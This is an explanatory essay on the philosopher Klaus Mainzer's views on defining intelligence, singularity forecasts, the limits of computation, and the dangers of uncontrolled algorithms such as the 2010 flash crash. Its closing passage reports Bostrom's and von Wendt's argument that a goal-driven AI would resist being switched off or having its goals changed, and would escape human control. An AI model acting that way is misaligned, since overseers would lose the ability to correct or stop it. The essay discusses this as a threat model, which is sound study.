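# Klaus Mainzer on superintelligence, the singularity and machines taking over

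## Who Klaus Mainzer is and what he means by intelligence

Klaus Mainzer (born 1947) is a German philosopher of science who works on complex systems, computability and artificial intelligence (AI). He studied mathematics, physics and philosophy, and wrote his 1973 doctoral thesis on mathematical constructivism, the view that a mathematical object exists only if someone can give a method for constructing it. His best-known book, *Thinking in Complexity* (1994), reached its fifth edition in 2007 and appeared in Japanese, Chinese, Polish and Russian. A complex system, such as an organism or a brain, consists of many interacting parts whose joint behaviour nobody can deduce from the parts taken singly. Mainzer has spent much of his career on mathematical models of how such systems organise themselves.

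Mainzer was a professor at Konstanz from 1981 to 1988 and then at Augsburg, where he became founding director of an institute for interdisciplinary computer science. In 2008 he moved to the Technical University of Munich (TUM) as professor of philosophy and theory of science. According to his TUM profile page, *Prof. Dr. Klaus Mainzer*, he was also founding director of the Munich Center for Technology in Society and has been an Emeritus of Excellence since 2016.

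He has been president of the European Academy of Sciences and Arts, a learned society based in Salzburg, since 24 November 2020. The academy announced the start of his term in *EASA President and Vice-Presidents* (2020), which also mentions his seat on the steering group for AI standards in Germany. The academy's general assembly re-elected him on 7 March 2025 (*ELECTION of a new Presidium*, 2025). He still held the office in April 2026, when the academy published *EASA President Klaus Mainzer elected as Honorary Member of the Moldovan Academy* (2026).

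### The book and its editions

Springer published *Künstliche Intelligenz – Wann übernehmen die Maschinen?* in 2016, in a series of short introductions to technical subjects. Mainzer begins with the history of AI, then covers automated logic, expert systems (programs that apply a specialist's knowledge as rules), language processing, evolutionary algorithms, neural networks, robots and networked infrastructure. He reaches superintelligence only in the tenth chapter, whose title ends in a question mark. He uses this order because he believes, as he writes in the preface, that people must know the foundations of algorithms before they can judge what algorithms will achieve and where their limits lie.

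For the second edition, *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2019), he added a section on quantum computing and two chapters, one on the safety of AI and one on responsibility. In a new foreword to the English translation, *Artificial intelligence* (2020), he called for the certification and verification of AI programs, a demand absent from the German prefaces. A Chinese translation followed in 2022.

Superintelligence usually means a system or network of systems that far exceeds human intelligence in nearly every field. The technological singularity is the predicted moment after which machines improve themselves and surpass or replace humans. Mainzer associates belief in the singularity with Silicon Valley and keeps some distance from it, but he does not dismiss the idea that machines will overtake people. The journalist Manuela Lenzen interviewed him for *Computer, klüger als der Mensch?* (2016),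 a magazine article on whether computers will become cleverer than humans. Helge Ritter, a professor of neuroinformatics at Bielefeld, told her he firmly expected that they would. Mainzer agreed, and thought that everyone who knows the technology comes to the same conclusion. The meaning of that conclusion depends on how "intelligent" is defined.

### A definition without a human yardstick

AI researchers traditionally described their subject as the simulation of intelligent human thinking and acting. Mainzer objects that nobody has defined "intelligent human thinking" or "acting", so the description doesn't explain what intelligence is. It also treats humans as the standard for intelligence, although evolution has produced many organisms that are intelligent to different degrees. And it fits poorly with the technical systems that already run much of civilisation, which often work well because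 they do things differently from people.

The best-known test that measures machines against humans is the one the British logician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. An observer exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner, and a machine counts as intelligent if and only if the observer cannot tell whether the partner is a person or a computer. In *Grenzen der KI* (2025), a chapter on the limits of AI, Mainzer presents the test as a consequence of the traditional definition, saying that Turing proposed a game of simulation because he thought of AI as simulation. The test then has the same faults as the definition. In one of the sample dialogues that Mainzer reprints, the machine waits about thirty seconds before it adds two five-digit numbers. A computer needs the pause only to seem human, so the test rewards a machine for hiding an ability.

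The objection is strongest against the words "if and only if". Read strictly, they mean that a wolf is not intelligent because it cannot type, and that a traffic control system is not intelligent because nobody would mistake it for a person. A defender of Turing can make the weaker claim that passing the test is good evidence of intelligence and failing it proves nothing. Mainzer's point about animals and infrastructure then loses its force, but the test still doesn't help an engineer compare two systems that both fail it.

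Mainzer takes the model for his own definition from physics. Einstein, he recalls, answered the question of what time is by pointing to what a clock measures, and so replaced a debate about the nature of time with a procedure. Mainzer wants something similar for intelligence, a definition that makes no reference to human beings and depends only on measurable properties of systems. His English wording is: "A system is called intelligent when it can solve problems independently and efficiently." He then turns this into a matter of degree. How intelligent a system is depends on "the degree of autonomy of the system", on how complex the problem is, and on how efficient the procedure is by which the system solves it. (The translator switches between independence, self-reliance and autonomy where the German has the one word *Selbstständigkeit*, so nothing hangs on the difference.)

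Computer scientists can measure complexity and efficiency, at least for precisely stated problems. A common measure of complexity is how fast the number of computing steps grows with the size of the input. Mainzer discusses the task of checking whether a logical formula is true whatever statements one puts into it. A program can always settle this for formulas built from whole statements with "and", "or", "not" and "if–then", but with known methods the computing time grows exponentially. A formula with 20 different statements allows about a million combinations of true and false, and one with 30 about a billion. Nobody has a comparable figure for the complexity of driving through Frankfurt or comforting a patient. Independence is also hard to quantify in general, though Mainzer points out that engineers have precisely defined its degrees for vehicles.

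### Cars, factories, swarms and chatbots

The book opens with a business traveller who names Frankfurt as the destination and reads the newspaper while the car drives there. The car finds the motorway, steers around a construction vehicle, follows the traffic rules and parks. Under the working definition, the car's degree of intelligence depends on how independently and efficiently it can reach a given destination.

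The owner still chooses the destination. Independence here applies to solving a problem, not to choosing which one to solve, so a system could be highly intelligent in Mainzer's sense and have no aims of its own. He does not think this is a reason to deny that a system is intelligent. He grants that people start every technical system, but says human intelligence also works within limits that evolution set and it did not choose.

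At the traveller's Frankfurt branch, customers enter special requests online and the semiconductor plant rearranges its production to suit them. A factory that organises itself like this meets Mainzer's definition of intelligence, although no single machine does all the thinking. Mainzer finds the same pattern in nature, where the intelligence of a swarm comes from the interaction of many animals. When a colony of ants settles on a short path to food, no ant has compared the routes. The colony solves the problem with very little energy and no outside direction, so it is the intelligent system on Mainzer's definition. The definition reflects his older work on complex systems in allowing a system to have any number of bodies.

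The two definitions of intelligence differ most clearly when applied to a chatbot. Mainzer wrote in 2025 that ChatGPT passes the Turing test in many areas of application but does not think logically or causally. He argued that it might reproduce the definition of a prime number from its training texts but could not work out whether a given number is prime. Such a program is intelligent in those areas of application by Turing's standard. Under the working definition, its degree of intelligence is high for drafting a school essay and low for arithmetic.

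That verdict on chatbots and mathematics is out of date. Language models in late 2026 prove theorems that had been open for decades, and they write large programs with little supervision. The definition fits these systems better than the verdict does, because it allows the same kind of system to reach a higher degree of intelligence as it solves harder problems. Mainzer had good reason to expect such progress. In *Grenzen der KI* (2022), an earlier book with the same main title, he and his Tübingen colleague Reinhard Kahle warned against drawing categorical limits for AI. They cited the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who published a bestseller in 1972 on what computers cannot do and gave a later edition the more cautious title *What Computers Still Can't Do*.

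### Single abilities and consciousness

If intelligence comes in degrees and relates to particular problems, machines can be ahead of people in some abilities and far behind in others. Mainzer thinks they have been ahead for a long time. In the German text, he limits this claim to single abilities ("einzelne Fähigkeiten"), a qualification missing from the English translation, and gives data processing speed and memory capacity as examples. Elsewhere in the book, he says that computers calculate more accurately than people and play better chess.

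He regards human intelligence as a hybrid of abilities that evolved over millions of years, often with the help of chance, so he does not see such feats as fragments of a complete intelligence that only humans have. Stick insects, wolves and people solve problems differently, and none of them represents intelligence as such.

The machines did not need consciousness to get ahead either. Mainzer compares this to flight. Engineers succeeded only once they understood the laws of aerodynamics, and with the jet aircraft they found a solution that evolution had not. In the same way, they can build systems that see, hear or reason without copying the brain. The comparison is persuasive only for the abilities he lists. A definition of intelligence that leaves out consciousness cannot by itself show that a machine could acquire every human ability without it. Mainzer separately answers the question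 of whether machines might become conscious.

### What the definition can rank

Mainzer names three quantities, each on a different scale, and gives no formula for combining them. His definition therefore ranks one system as more intelligent than another only if the first is at least as independent, solves problems at least as complex, solves them at least as efficiently, and is better in at least one of these respects. Suppose one car can drive anywhere without help but takes long detours, while another always finds the best route but hands control back to the driver in snow. The first car is more independent and the second is more efficient, so the definition doesn't rank them.

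Adding up the scores requires deciding how many points of efficiency make up for one point of independence. Multiplying them gives yet another ranking. For example, a pocket calculator is very efficient but has almost no independence, since a person must press every key. It would get a fair intelligence score if the two were added, but a score near zero if they were multiplied. Mainzer gives no reason to prefer either method.

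Even efficiency does not give a single ranking, because it can be measured by time or by energy. A supercomputer is faster than the brain at a long calculation. But Lenzen reports that a supercomputer uses as much electricity as a small town, while the brain uses only 20 watts, and Mainzer draws the same contrast in his book.

A chess program counts as intelligent under Mainzer's definition because it solves problems by itself and efficiently, though it is useless for almost everything else. Maksym Staskiv (2021), in *Evolution of artificial intelligence*, a review of the English edition, took the definition to require much more, namely a system that can solve any task it is set without outside influence. Ranking a chess program against a person overall raises a further difficulty, because someone has to decide which problems to include and how much weight to give each. If they choose things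 that people find useful or difficult, the ranking again depends on a human standard.

The comparison with humans came back in Mainzer's own writing, where he and Kahle state, citing Turing, that AI is measured against human intelligence. They may only have been describing the field's habit. Still, they chose as the chapter's epigraph a passage in which the European Commission's expert group on AI calls intelligence "a vague concept" and reports that researchers mostly speak of rationality instead, meaning the ability to choose the best action for a goal, given certain criteria and the available resources. That definition has gaps too, but it makes clear that somebody must supply the criteria. The same is true of Mainzer's word "efficiently", which can't be applied without them.

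So "more intelligent than humans" has no single meaning on his definition. It can mean better at some particular task, which computers achieved decades ago. It can mean a higher total score, but then the claim is neither true nor false until someone fixes the weights. It can also mean better in every respect in nearly every field, which is close to the definition of superintelligence. People could still argue about which fields to include and how many exceptions "nearly" permits. But the missing formula matters least here, because a system that far ahead would score higher than humans under any weighting that did not rest mainly on the exceptions. Mainzer did not specify which meaning he had in mind when he agreed with Ritter. Anyone who puts a date on the singularity should also specify which one they mean.

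## Forecasts of a singularity and the limits of computation

The best-known dates for the singularity come from the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who argued for them in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and again in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). His argument runs as follows:

1. The computing power that a dollar buys has grown exponentially for decades. In 2024 Kurzweil showed a reporter a curve of this growth that starts in 1938, according to the online newsroom of the carmaker Porsche.
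2. The growth will continue, because each advance makes the next one easier to design. Kurzweil calls this the law of accelerating returns.
3. By 2029, AI will therefore match or surpass people in every intellectual field.
4. People will then merge their minds with machines, and the singularity will arrive by 2045.

In *Ray Kurzweil’s manifesto of technological utopia*, a review of the second book, Sarosiek (2025) objects that Kurzweil appeals to past growth and neglects the limits that physics and energy supply could place on it. Many of Kurzweil's earlier predictions missed their dates, and Sarosiek finds no satisfactory explanation for this in the book. He also argues that faster processing does not create meaning, which intelligence in the human sense requires. This last objection has little force under Mainzer's working definition, by which an intelligent system only has to solve problems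 by itself and efficiently.

Mainzer's book has a section called "Singularität und Superintelligenz?", and he states his position briefly in the preface and introduction. He accepts there that computing capacity grows exponentially and that learning algorithms become more powerful with it. He reports the belief that one can predict when AI will replace people, but gives no date himself. Some years earlier, he had tried the kind of calculation used to make such predictions.

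### Counting the brain's operations

Haupt (2009), in *Können Roboter lieben?*, interviewed Mainzer together with Martin Buss, a professor of control engineering at TUM. Mainzer estimated the computing capacity of the brain from the number of its neurons (nerve cells), the average number of connections per neuron, and a speed of only 200 operations a second:

10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections × 200 operations a second = 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second

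He then applied Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip, and roughly its computing power, doubles at regular intervals. Some people put the interval at 12 months and others at 18. Depending on the interval, he said, an ordinary laptop could overtake the brain as early as the 2020s.

The choice matters a great deal. Mainzer did not say how fast a laptop was in 2009, but 2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second is a reasonable figure. The brain is then a million times faster, so the laptop needs about 20 doublings in speed to catch up. The table shows the year in which this happens for Mainzer's estimate of the brain's speed and for one a thousand times higher.

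| Doubling time | Brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ | Brain at 2 × 10¹⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2029 | 2039 |
| 18 months | 2039 | 2054 |
| 24 months | 2049 | 2069 |

Only a doubling time of 12 months gives a date in the 2020s. With a doubling time of 18 months, the laptop of 2009 would have had to be about a hundred times faster than assumed here to give the same date. Errors in the estimate of the brain's computing power affect the date less. Even if Mainzer's estimate was too low by a factor of a thousand, the laptop needs only ten more doublings.

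Buss gave a later date in the same interview. He expected an ordinary computer to have more computing power than one human brain in 2051, and more than all living people together in 2057. The first date fits a doubling time of about 25 months. But going from one brain to about ten billion takes 33 doublings, so computing power would have to double about every two months to reach the second date six years later. Buss didn't explain how he arrived at these dates.

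Mainzer added that not everything in the brain is computing power, a caveat that applies to every date in the table. The brain's activity also makes feeling and imagination possible, he said, and putting those into a computer would take a further leap. Buss thought it fortunate that nobody yet knew the principle on which the brain works, because engineers could otherwise implement it in silicon and get a machine that thinks a million times faster than a person.

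Hardware had reached Mainzer's figure by the time his book came out. Ritter told Lenzen in 2016 that the fastest computer, then in China, performed 3 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. One operation on a chip may not correspond exactly to one signal in the brain, but the machine was clearly in the right range, and it was nowhere near human intelligence. Ritter explained that "we have the canvas, but not yet the picture". Computing power was necessary but not sufficient. Somebody also had to find the right algorithms and data, and Moore's law cannot be used to predict when that will happen. This is a serious problem for Kurzweil's inference from growing power to human-level AI.

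Mainzer nevertheless agreed with Ritter that machines will become more intelligent than people. His main reservation is about what such machines could do.

### What no program can decide

Mainzer writes that even a superintelligence would be subject to the laws of logic, mathematics and physics. He considers it one of the book's essential insights that supercomputers, however fast, do not change the logical and mathematical foundations that human intelligence has proved.

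The most important of these foundations goes back to 1936, when Turing described an idealised computer. It has an unlimited tape divided into squares, and a head that reads, writes and erases symbols according to a fixed list of instructions. According to a thesis of the logician Alonzo Church, such a Turing machine can carry out every algorithm. In a chapter for Heichele's collection *Mensch – Natur – Technik* (2020), Mainzer calls this thesis the only axiom computer science needs beyond those of mathematics. If it is true, no digital computer, including one that runs a superintelligence, can do anything that Turing machines cannot.

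Computers cannot solve the halting problem, the question of whether a given program with a given input will eventually stop or run forever. The problem is undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm gives the right answer in every case.

To prove this, suppose a program H could always correctly determine whether a given program would stop on a given input. A programmer could then use H to build another program, D. When D receives the text of a program, it uses H to check whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. D loops forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. Now suppose D receives its own text. If H predicts that D will stop, D runs forever, and if H predicts that D will run forever, D stops. H is wrong in both cases, so no program can always make this prediction correctly.

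Mainzer notes that the logician Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem follows from this. Suppose a formal system could prove every mathematical truth and nothing false. A computer could then list its proofs until it reached a proof that a given program stops or a proof that it doesn't. That would solve the halting problem, so no such system exists.

Neither argument depends on the computer's speed, which supports Mainzer's point about supercomputers. But the theorem rules out only a method that works for all programs. It leaves open how many individual cases a clever machine could settle.

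### Problems that take too long

Many problems are decidable in principle but impractical to solve. One example is finding out whether a logical formula can be true. If the formula contains n different statements, there are 2ⁿ combinations of true and false. A computer that checks a billion combinations per second needs about one second to try them all for 30 statements, but about 40 trillion years for 100.

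A computer 1,000 times faster would still need 40 billion years for the 100 statements, roughly three times the age of the universe. In one second it could handle 40 statements instead of the older machine's 30, because 2¹⁰ is about 1,000. Each doubling of computing power adds only one statement, so the exponential growth described by Moore's law produces only linear growth in the size of the problems a computer can handle in a given time.

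Computer scientists use complexity classes to describe this difference. P contains the problems an algorithm can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. NP contains the problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution that quickly. The formula problem is in NP because an algorithm can quickly check one combination. It is also NP-complete, meaning that a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

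This limit is less certain than the one set by the halting problem, because nobody has proved that a fast algorithm is impossible. Whether P equals NP was still an open question in December 2026, according to *Quanta Magazine*'s *Dual proofs of the longstanding "VP versus VNP" conjecture*. If the two classes are equal, a better algorithm might achieve what faster hardware cannot, and a superintelligence might find it.

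Even if they differ, the hard cases may be rare in practice. Formulas from engineering often have a structure that lets programs skip nearly all the combinations. In his chapter for Heichele, Mainzer describes a similar shortcut in Libratus, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University. It temporarily cut off branches of the game that contained bad moves, and it learned by playing millions of hands against itself. Mainzer argues that the intuition poker players rely on also comes from earlier learning, and that a human player has done far less of it than Libratus. He expects people's intuition to look outdated once such software makes decisions in business and politics.

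### Where the ceiling lies

The Libratus example counts against using the limits of computation as reassurance. People cannot search 2¹⁰⁰ combinations either, and nobody has described a method that would let a person decide every case of the halting problem. The limits restrict what machines can do, but they do not rule out machines surpassing people. Physics doesn't rule it out either, since the brain is a physical system that runs on very little power.

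Mainzer seems to want more from the argument. He told Lenzen that people should not undersell human judgement, since they had gained precise insights into mathematical problems long before there were computers. Turing's proof is a good example. But humans are subject to the limits they discovered, and AI systems now prove new theorems too. The argument does rule out an all-powerful superintelligence that could solve any problem given enough computing power.

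In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Landgrebe and Smith use a different argument to reach a stronger conclusion, that human-level AI is impossible for mathematical reasons. They argue that human intelligence is a capability of the brain and nervous system, and that nobody can model such a complex system mathematically in a way that would run on a computer. They therefore think it is a mistake to fear that AI will radically change human beings and the social order.

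Mainzer, himself a theorist of complex systems, does not draw this conclusion. He accepts that nobody can completely calculate nature and life, but thinks people can still analyse the laws by which such systems develop. The main question is whether a machine needs a model of the brain to do what the brain does. The program Libratus won at poker without such a model, much as jet aircraft fly without flapping their wings.

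Landgrebe and Smith could reply that poker, unlike a conversation or a working day, has fixed rules. This reply was more persuasive before language models learned to converse and to write large programs from loosely worded requests. Landgrebe and Smith would now need to explain why the remaining open-ended tasks differ in kind from those machines have already mastered.

### Analogue and quantum computers

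Mainzer holds that other kinds of computer need not share the limits of digital ones. A digital computer works with separate values such as 0 and 1 and can only approximate continuous quantities like pressure or temperature. An analogue computer represents them directly, for example as voltages. In *Grenzen der KI*, he argues that some problems no digital computer can decide become decidable in a theory of computing with real numbers, which can have infinitely many decimal places.

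His main example concerns neural networks, in which numbers called weights set the strength of the connections between artificial neurons. What a network can compute in theory depends on the weights:

- With whole numbers as weights, simple networks recognise only the same patterns of symbols as finite automata, which are machines with a fixed, limited memory.
- With fractions as weights, networks with feedback loops can do whatever a Turing machine can do.
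- With arbitrary real numbers as weights, they can do as much as certain Turing machines that also consult an "oracle", an imagined source of answers that the machine could not work out for itself.

The real-valued networks get their power from the infinitely many digits of a single weight. These digits could record, for every program, whether it stops. But no physical device has infinite precision. If an engineer can set and measure a voltage between 0 and 1 to a millionth of a volt, it carries about 20 binary digits, enough for yes-or-no answers about 20 programs. Answers about 1,000 programs would require a precision of one part in 10³⁰¹. The engineer would also have to know the answers in advance to set the voltage correctly. With limited precision, the weight is in effect a fraction, and the network can do no more than a Turing machine.

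Mainzer also contrasts Gödel's result that some sets of whole numbers are undecidable with the logician Alfred Tarski's proof that every set definable over the real numbers is decidable. The contrast is correct, but it reflects a difference between the two questions rather than between types of computer, so it doesn't support the case for analogue hardware. An ordinary digital computer can run Tarski's procedure, at least when the only numbers written in the formulas are whole numbers.

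Analogue components might still do some tasks faster or with less energy. Mainzer sees considerable potential for them in medical imaging, where a computer has to reconstruct an organ from measurements. He also hopes for progress from memristors, electrical components whose resistance depends on the current that has already passed through them. They are somewhat like connections in the brain, which change with use.

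Quantum computers cannot solve the halting problem either, because a Turing machine can simulate them, although the simulation may take exponentially longer. Their advantage is speed on particular problems. Mainzer writes that they can provably solve problems in polynomial time (a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length) for which classical computers need longer. This is too strong for the standard example, splitting a large number into its prime factors. A fast quantum algorithm exists and no fast classical one is publicly known, but nobody has proved that a fast classical algorithm is impossible.

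When a search has no structure to exploit, the best quantum algorithm reduces 2ⁿ steps to about 2ⁿᐟ². At a billion steps per second, the formula with 100 statements would take 13 days, but one with 200 would again take 40 trillion years.

Mainzer calls for a hybrid AI that combines digital, analogue and quantum computing in circuits modelled on the brain. Such machines might be much faster and more efficient than today's. But if they fulfilled his hopes, they would raise the practical ceiling further above human level and weaken any reassurance it offers.

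### The forecasts in late 2026

By late 2026, researchers could measure the abilities of AI directly instead of inferring them from the speed of chips. METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length was about an hour in March 2025 and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks. It doubles about every 3.6 months, far faster than the 12 or 18 months of Moore's law.

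Extending this trend is as risky as extending Moore's law was in 2009. If the doubling time stayed at 3.6 months, models would complete tasks that take a person about 17 working years by the end of 2029. If it rose to 7 months, they would complete tasks that take only about half a working year. The tasks are also largely software tasks with checkable answers, so even the faster trend would not establish Kurzweil's claim about every intellectual field.

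Some forecasters nevertheless expect that level before Kurzweil does. The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its scenario "AI 2027", published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. The update gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. It forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. The main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. The argument is a version of Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, applied to AI research instead of chips.

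The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and a chance of about 20 per cent that AI would rapidly improve itself beyond every human expert before 2029. Kurzweil's date of 2029 falls between two current estimates, but his curve of computing power per dollar did not settle the matter for either side. The limits that Mainzer emphasises did not settle it either, because a machine could replace every human researcher without being able to decide the halting problem.

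## Why algorithms out of control worry him more than conscious machines

Mainzer agrees that machines will surpass people, but he warns of a danger that could come earlier, from programs far less intelligent than people. Lenzen quotes him as saying that people must take their responsibility seriously and "keep these algorithms in hand, before the development blows up in our faces". In the introduction to his book, Mainzer also calls for basic research across disciplines so that algorithms do not run out of control.

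Lenzen writes in her article that people should fear world domination by algorithms more than by combat robots. This comparison is hers, not Mainzer's, and it concerns weapons rather than conscious machines. Conscious machines seem to worry Mainzer less, but this is an inference from how he discusses the two subjects. He wants action on algorithms now, whereas he has discussed machine consciousness calmly, as a possibility for later centuries.

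Mainzer is concerned about algorithms because societies depend on them to run traffic, energy supply, trade and medicine. In his view, the algorithms form complex systems with the machines and people they connect, and these systems, even if they are not conscious, can behave in ways nobody intended.

### Dependence on algorithms

Power grids show why people cannot simply switch the algorithms off. Mainzer's lecture slides *Zukunft des Verhältnisses Mensch und Autonome Maschine* describe grids that join many small suppliers, such as solar roofs and wind farms. Houses in such a grid both consume and produce energy, and only intelligent information systems can coordinate generation, storage and load. In medicine, Lenzen reports, even specialists can no longer keep track of all the publications, biomarkers and genetic analyses. Ulrich Horst, a professor of financial mathematics in Berlin, told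 her that high-frequency trades take fractions of a second, less time than a person needs to press a button.

Ritter, the neuroinformatics professor, is less troubled by this dependence. People depend on electricity too, he told Lenzen, and most consider it a blessing. He is right that dependence alone is no reason for alarm, but it does make failures more serious. According to TUM's summary of Mainzer's book *Leben als Maschine?* (2010), technical systems must become more adaptive, autonomous and intelligent to cope with a complex world, but greater autonomy makes them harder for people to predict and control.

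### How complex systems surprise people

In nonlinear systems, unlike linear ones, small causes can have large effects. In *Challenges of Complexity in the 21st Century*, Mainzer (2009) recalls that the mathematician Henri Poincaré found such behaviour in astronomy in 1892. When more than two bodies attract one another, their paths can become irregular, even though the laws of motion fully determine them. Paths that start from almost identical positions can then move apart exponentially.

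If the error in a forecast starts at one millionth of the size that would make the forecast useless and doubles every day, the forecast is good for about 20 days. Instruments a thousand times more accurate would add only ten days.

Complex systems also produce patterns that none of their parts contains. In Mainzer's example, traffic flows until the density of cars passes a critical point, and then jams form, often without any single cause. He compares this to water, which freezes at zero degrees although no single molecule freezes. Physicists call such an abrupt change in the whole system a phase transition.

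Extreme events are more common in many complex systems than people expect. Mainzer wrote the article during the financial crisis and criticised the use of the bell curve to describe markets. On a bell curve, a fluctuation of ten standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) is more than 10¹⁶ times rarer than one of five. Many complex systems instead follow a power law, in which the probability of an event of size x is proportional to x⁻ᵃ for a fixed a. If a is 3, an event twice as large is only eight times rarer. A bank that wrongly assumes a bell curve will therefore hardly prepare for a crash.

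Mainzer's slides use an airport to illustrate a further difficulty engineers face with infrastructure. The airport's many components affect one another, but their designers have formally specified only some of them, and without a common set of meanings. For example, one program might record a departure when the aircraft leaves the gate, and another when it takes off. As a result, nobody can check whether the whole system is consistent and complete. Neural networks add the black-box problem, because even their engineers often cannot trace why they produced a particular output.

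This shows that complex systems can get out of control, but only actual cases can show how often they do and how serious the danger is. Complex systems can also work well. Ant colonies find their food, and the same slides describe networked technical systems as robust against disturbances and able to adapt.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Mainzer writes in the slides that algorithms in high-frequency trading can trigger crises that people no longer take part in and can no longer control. The best-known possible example is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

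At 2:32 p.m., a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The contracts were worth about 4.1 billion dollars. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and soon began to resell them to one another. In 14 seconds, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200 contracts.

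This passing back and forth raised the volume, so the program sold faster, although few lasting buyers remained. It finished in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size by the same company had taken more than five hours.

A simplified calculation shows how such a loop can get out of control. Suppose that each contract the program sells leads to k trades in the next minute. A volume of V contracts then produces a volume of 0.09 × k × V a minute later. If k is 10, the volume is multiplied by 0.9 each minute, and after 20 minutes the burst of trading has shrunk to 12 per cent of its original size. If k is 12, the factor is 1.08, and in the same time the burst grows to more than four and a half times its original size. The threshold between shrinking and growing is a k of about 11, which is comparable to the critical density of cars on a road.

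The disturbance spread to individual shares. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices more than 60 per cent above or below those of moments before. Some shares sold for a cent or less, and others for as much as 100,000 dollars.

The crash fits Mainzer's premises well. None of the programs involved was conscious or even very intelligent, and the harm came from how they interacted. Horst told Lenzen that the algorithms are not at fault in such crashes. The people who program them all think very similarly, he said, so the programs sometimes all do the same thing and amplify the movement.

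But people played a larger part in the crash than Mainzer's description suggests. A company chose a selling rule that ignored the price. In 2015 US authorities also charged a British trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with contributing to the crash through orders he never meant to fill. At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard that people had set up in advance at the exchange paused trading in the futures for five seconds, and prices there began to recover. Nobody could have intervened by hand in those seconds, but the market as a whole remained under human control.

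### Outages without a common cause

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, technology outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. In the same week, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were linked or that there had been a cyberattack. Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage.

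Complexity theory predicts effects without a single cause, but the outages cannot test it if a common cause and the lack of one would both confirm it. The simplest reading would be that several separate faults happened close together. These faults would support Mainzer's premise about dependence, since one network fault was enough to stop a country's trains, but they would not be evidence of a single system running out of control.

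A different case would fit his argument better. Suppose an AI system finds many flaws in software, organisations hurry to repair them, and a hasty repair causes an outage. A useful ability of AI would then have led to unintended harm through the reactions of people and institutions. But if investigators could easily trace the causes, explaining even this case would not require the more dramatic parts of complexity theory.

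### Predictable people

Mainzer is also alarmed by how easily algorithms can predict human behaviour. He told Lenzen that he used to think scientists might one day describe the brain in equations and solve them to predict what people will do. They no longer need the equations, he said, because programs can find patterns of behaviour in large amounts of data. A quantum physicist had told him that his behaviour was much easier to predict than an elementary particle's, and he found this frightening.

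The comparison is less alarming than it sounds, because quantum theory gives only probabilities for much of what a single particle does, and almost anything is easier to predict. The concern behind it is still reasonable. In his slides, Mainzer warns that personal profiles of citizens are becoming ever more complete, and that the authorities can also use crime-prevention methods for spying.

Predicting people's behaviour poses a different danger from the flash crash. A company or an intelligence service that does this may have its algorithms under perfect control, but the people whose data it uses have lost control to other people. Mainzer's phrase about keeping algorithms in hand covers both dangers, though a safeguard that pauses a runaway market does not protect anyone from surveillance.

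### His view of machine consciousness

In the 2009 interview with Haupt, Mainzer said he could imagine machines having consciousness, and therefore feelings, in later centuries. He saw robots' sensors as first steps towards sensation, and technology as a continuation of the evolution that began with microbes. Buss, the engineer, disliked the comparison because it reminded him of films in which robots eliminate people.

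Mainzer was more concerned about feelings that people might wrongly attribute to a machine. He said that if a robot that turns bedridden patients has a face, the patients may expect to communicate with it as they do with a nurse, and they could be greatly disappointed.

Mainzer doesn't rule out conscious machines because of his theory of the brain. In his 2009 article, he describes the brain as a complex system in which nerve cells organise themselves into large patterns, though no single cell feels or thinks. He interprets consciousness as one of the patterns that dominate the behaviour of the whole. On this view, there is no obvious reason why the same kind of pattern could not arise in a machine. He also claims that the theory can explain subjective experience, but he offers too little support for this. Even a perfect correlation between brain patterns and feelings would not explain why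 the patterns feel like anything.

The argument about algorithms does not depend on whether machines are conscious. The trading programs of 2010 would have caused the same crash either way. Mainzer also keeps the two subjects apart in his book. He discusses emotions and consciousness in the chapter on neural networks, and superintelligence three chapters later.

### The wrong goal

A machine could be dangerous without being conscious or belonging to a complex system that nobody understands. In *Superintelligenz* (2014), the German edition of his book, the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that people dominate the earth because they are somewhat cleverer than other animals, and that the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas. In the same way, he argues, humanity's fate would depend on a machine with greater general intelligence than people have. If its preferences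 conflicted with human values, it would prevent people from replacing it or changing those preferences, so people would have only one chance to get them right.

Karl von Wendt, a German novelist with a doctorate on AI, explained the reasoning to Reinhard Heil in the interview *Künstliche Intelligenz außer Kontrolle?* (2024). Suppose a system has a goal and can plan with a model of the world that includes itself. It cannot reach that goal if somebody switches it off or changes the goal. Avoiding both therefore helps with almost any goal, as does gaining power. In Bostrom's example, which came up in the interview, a system tasked with making paper clips escapes human control so that nobody can stop it.

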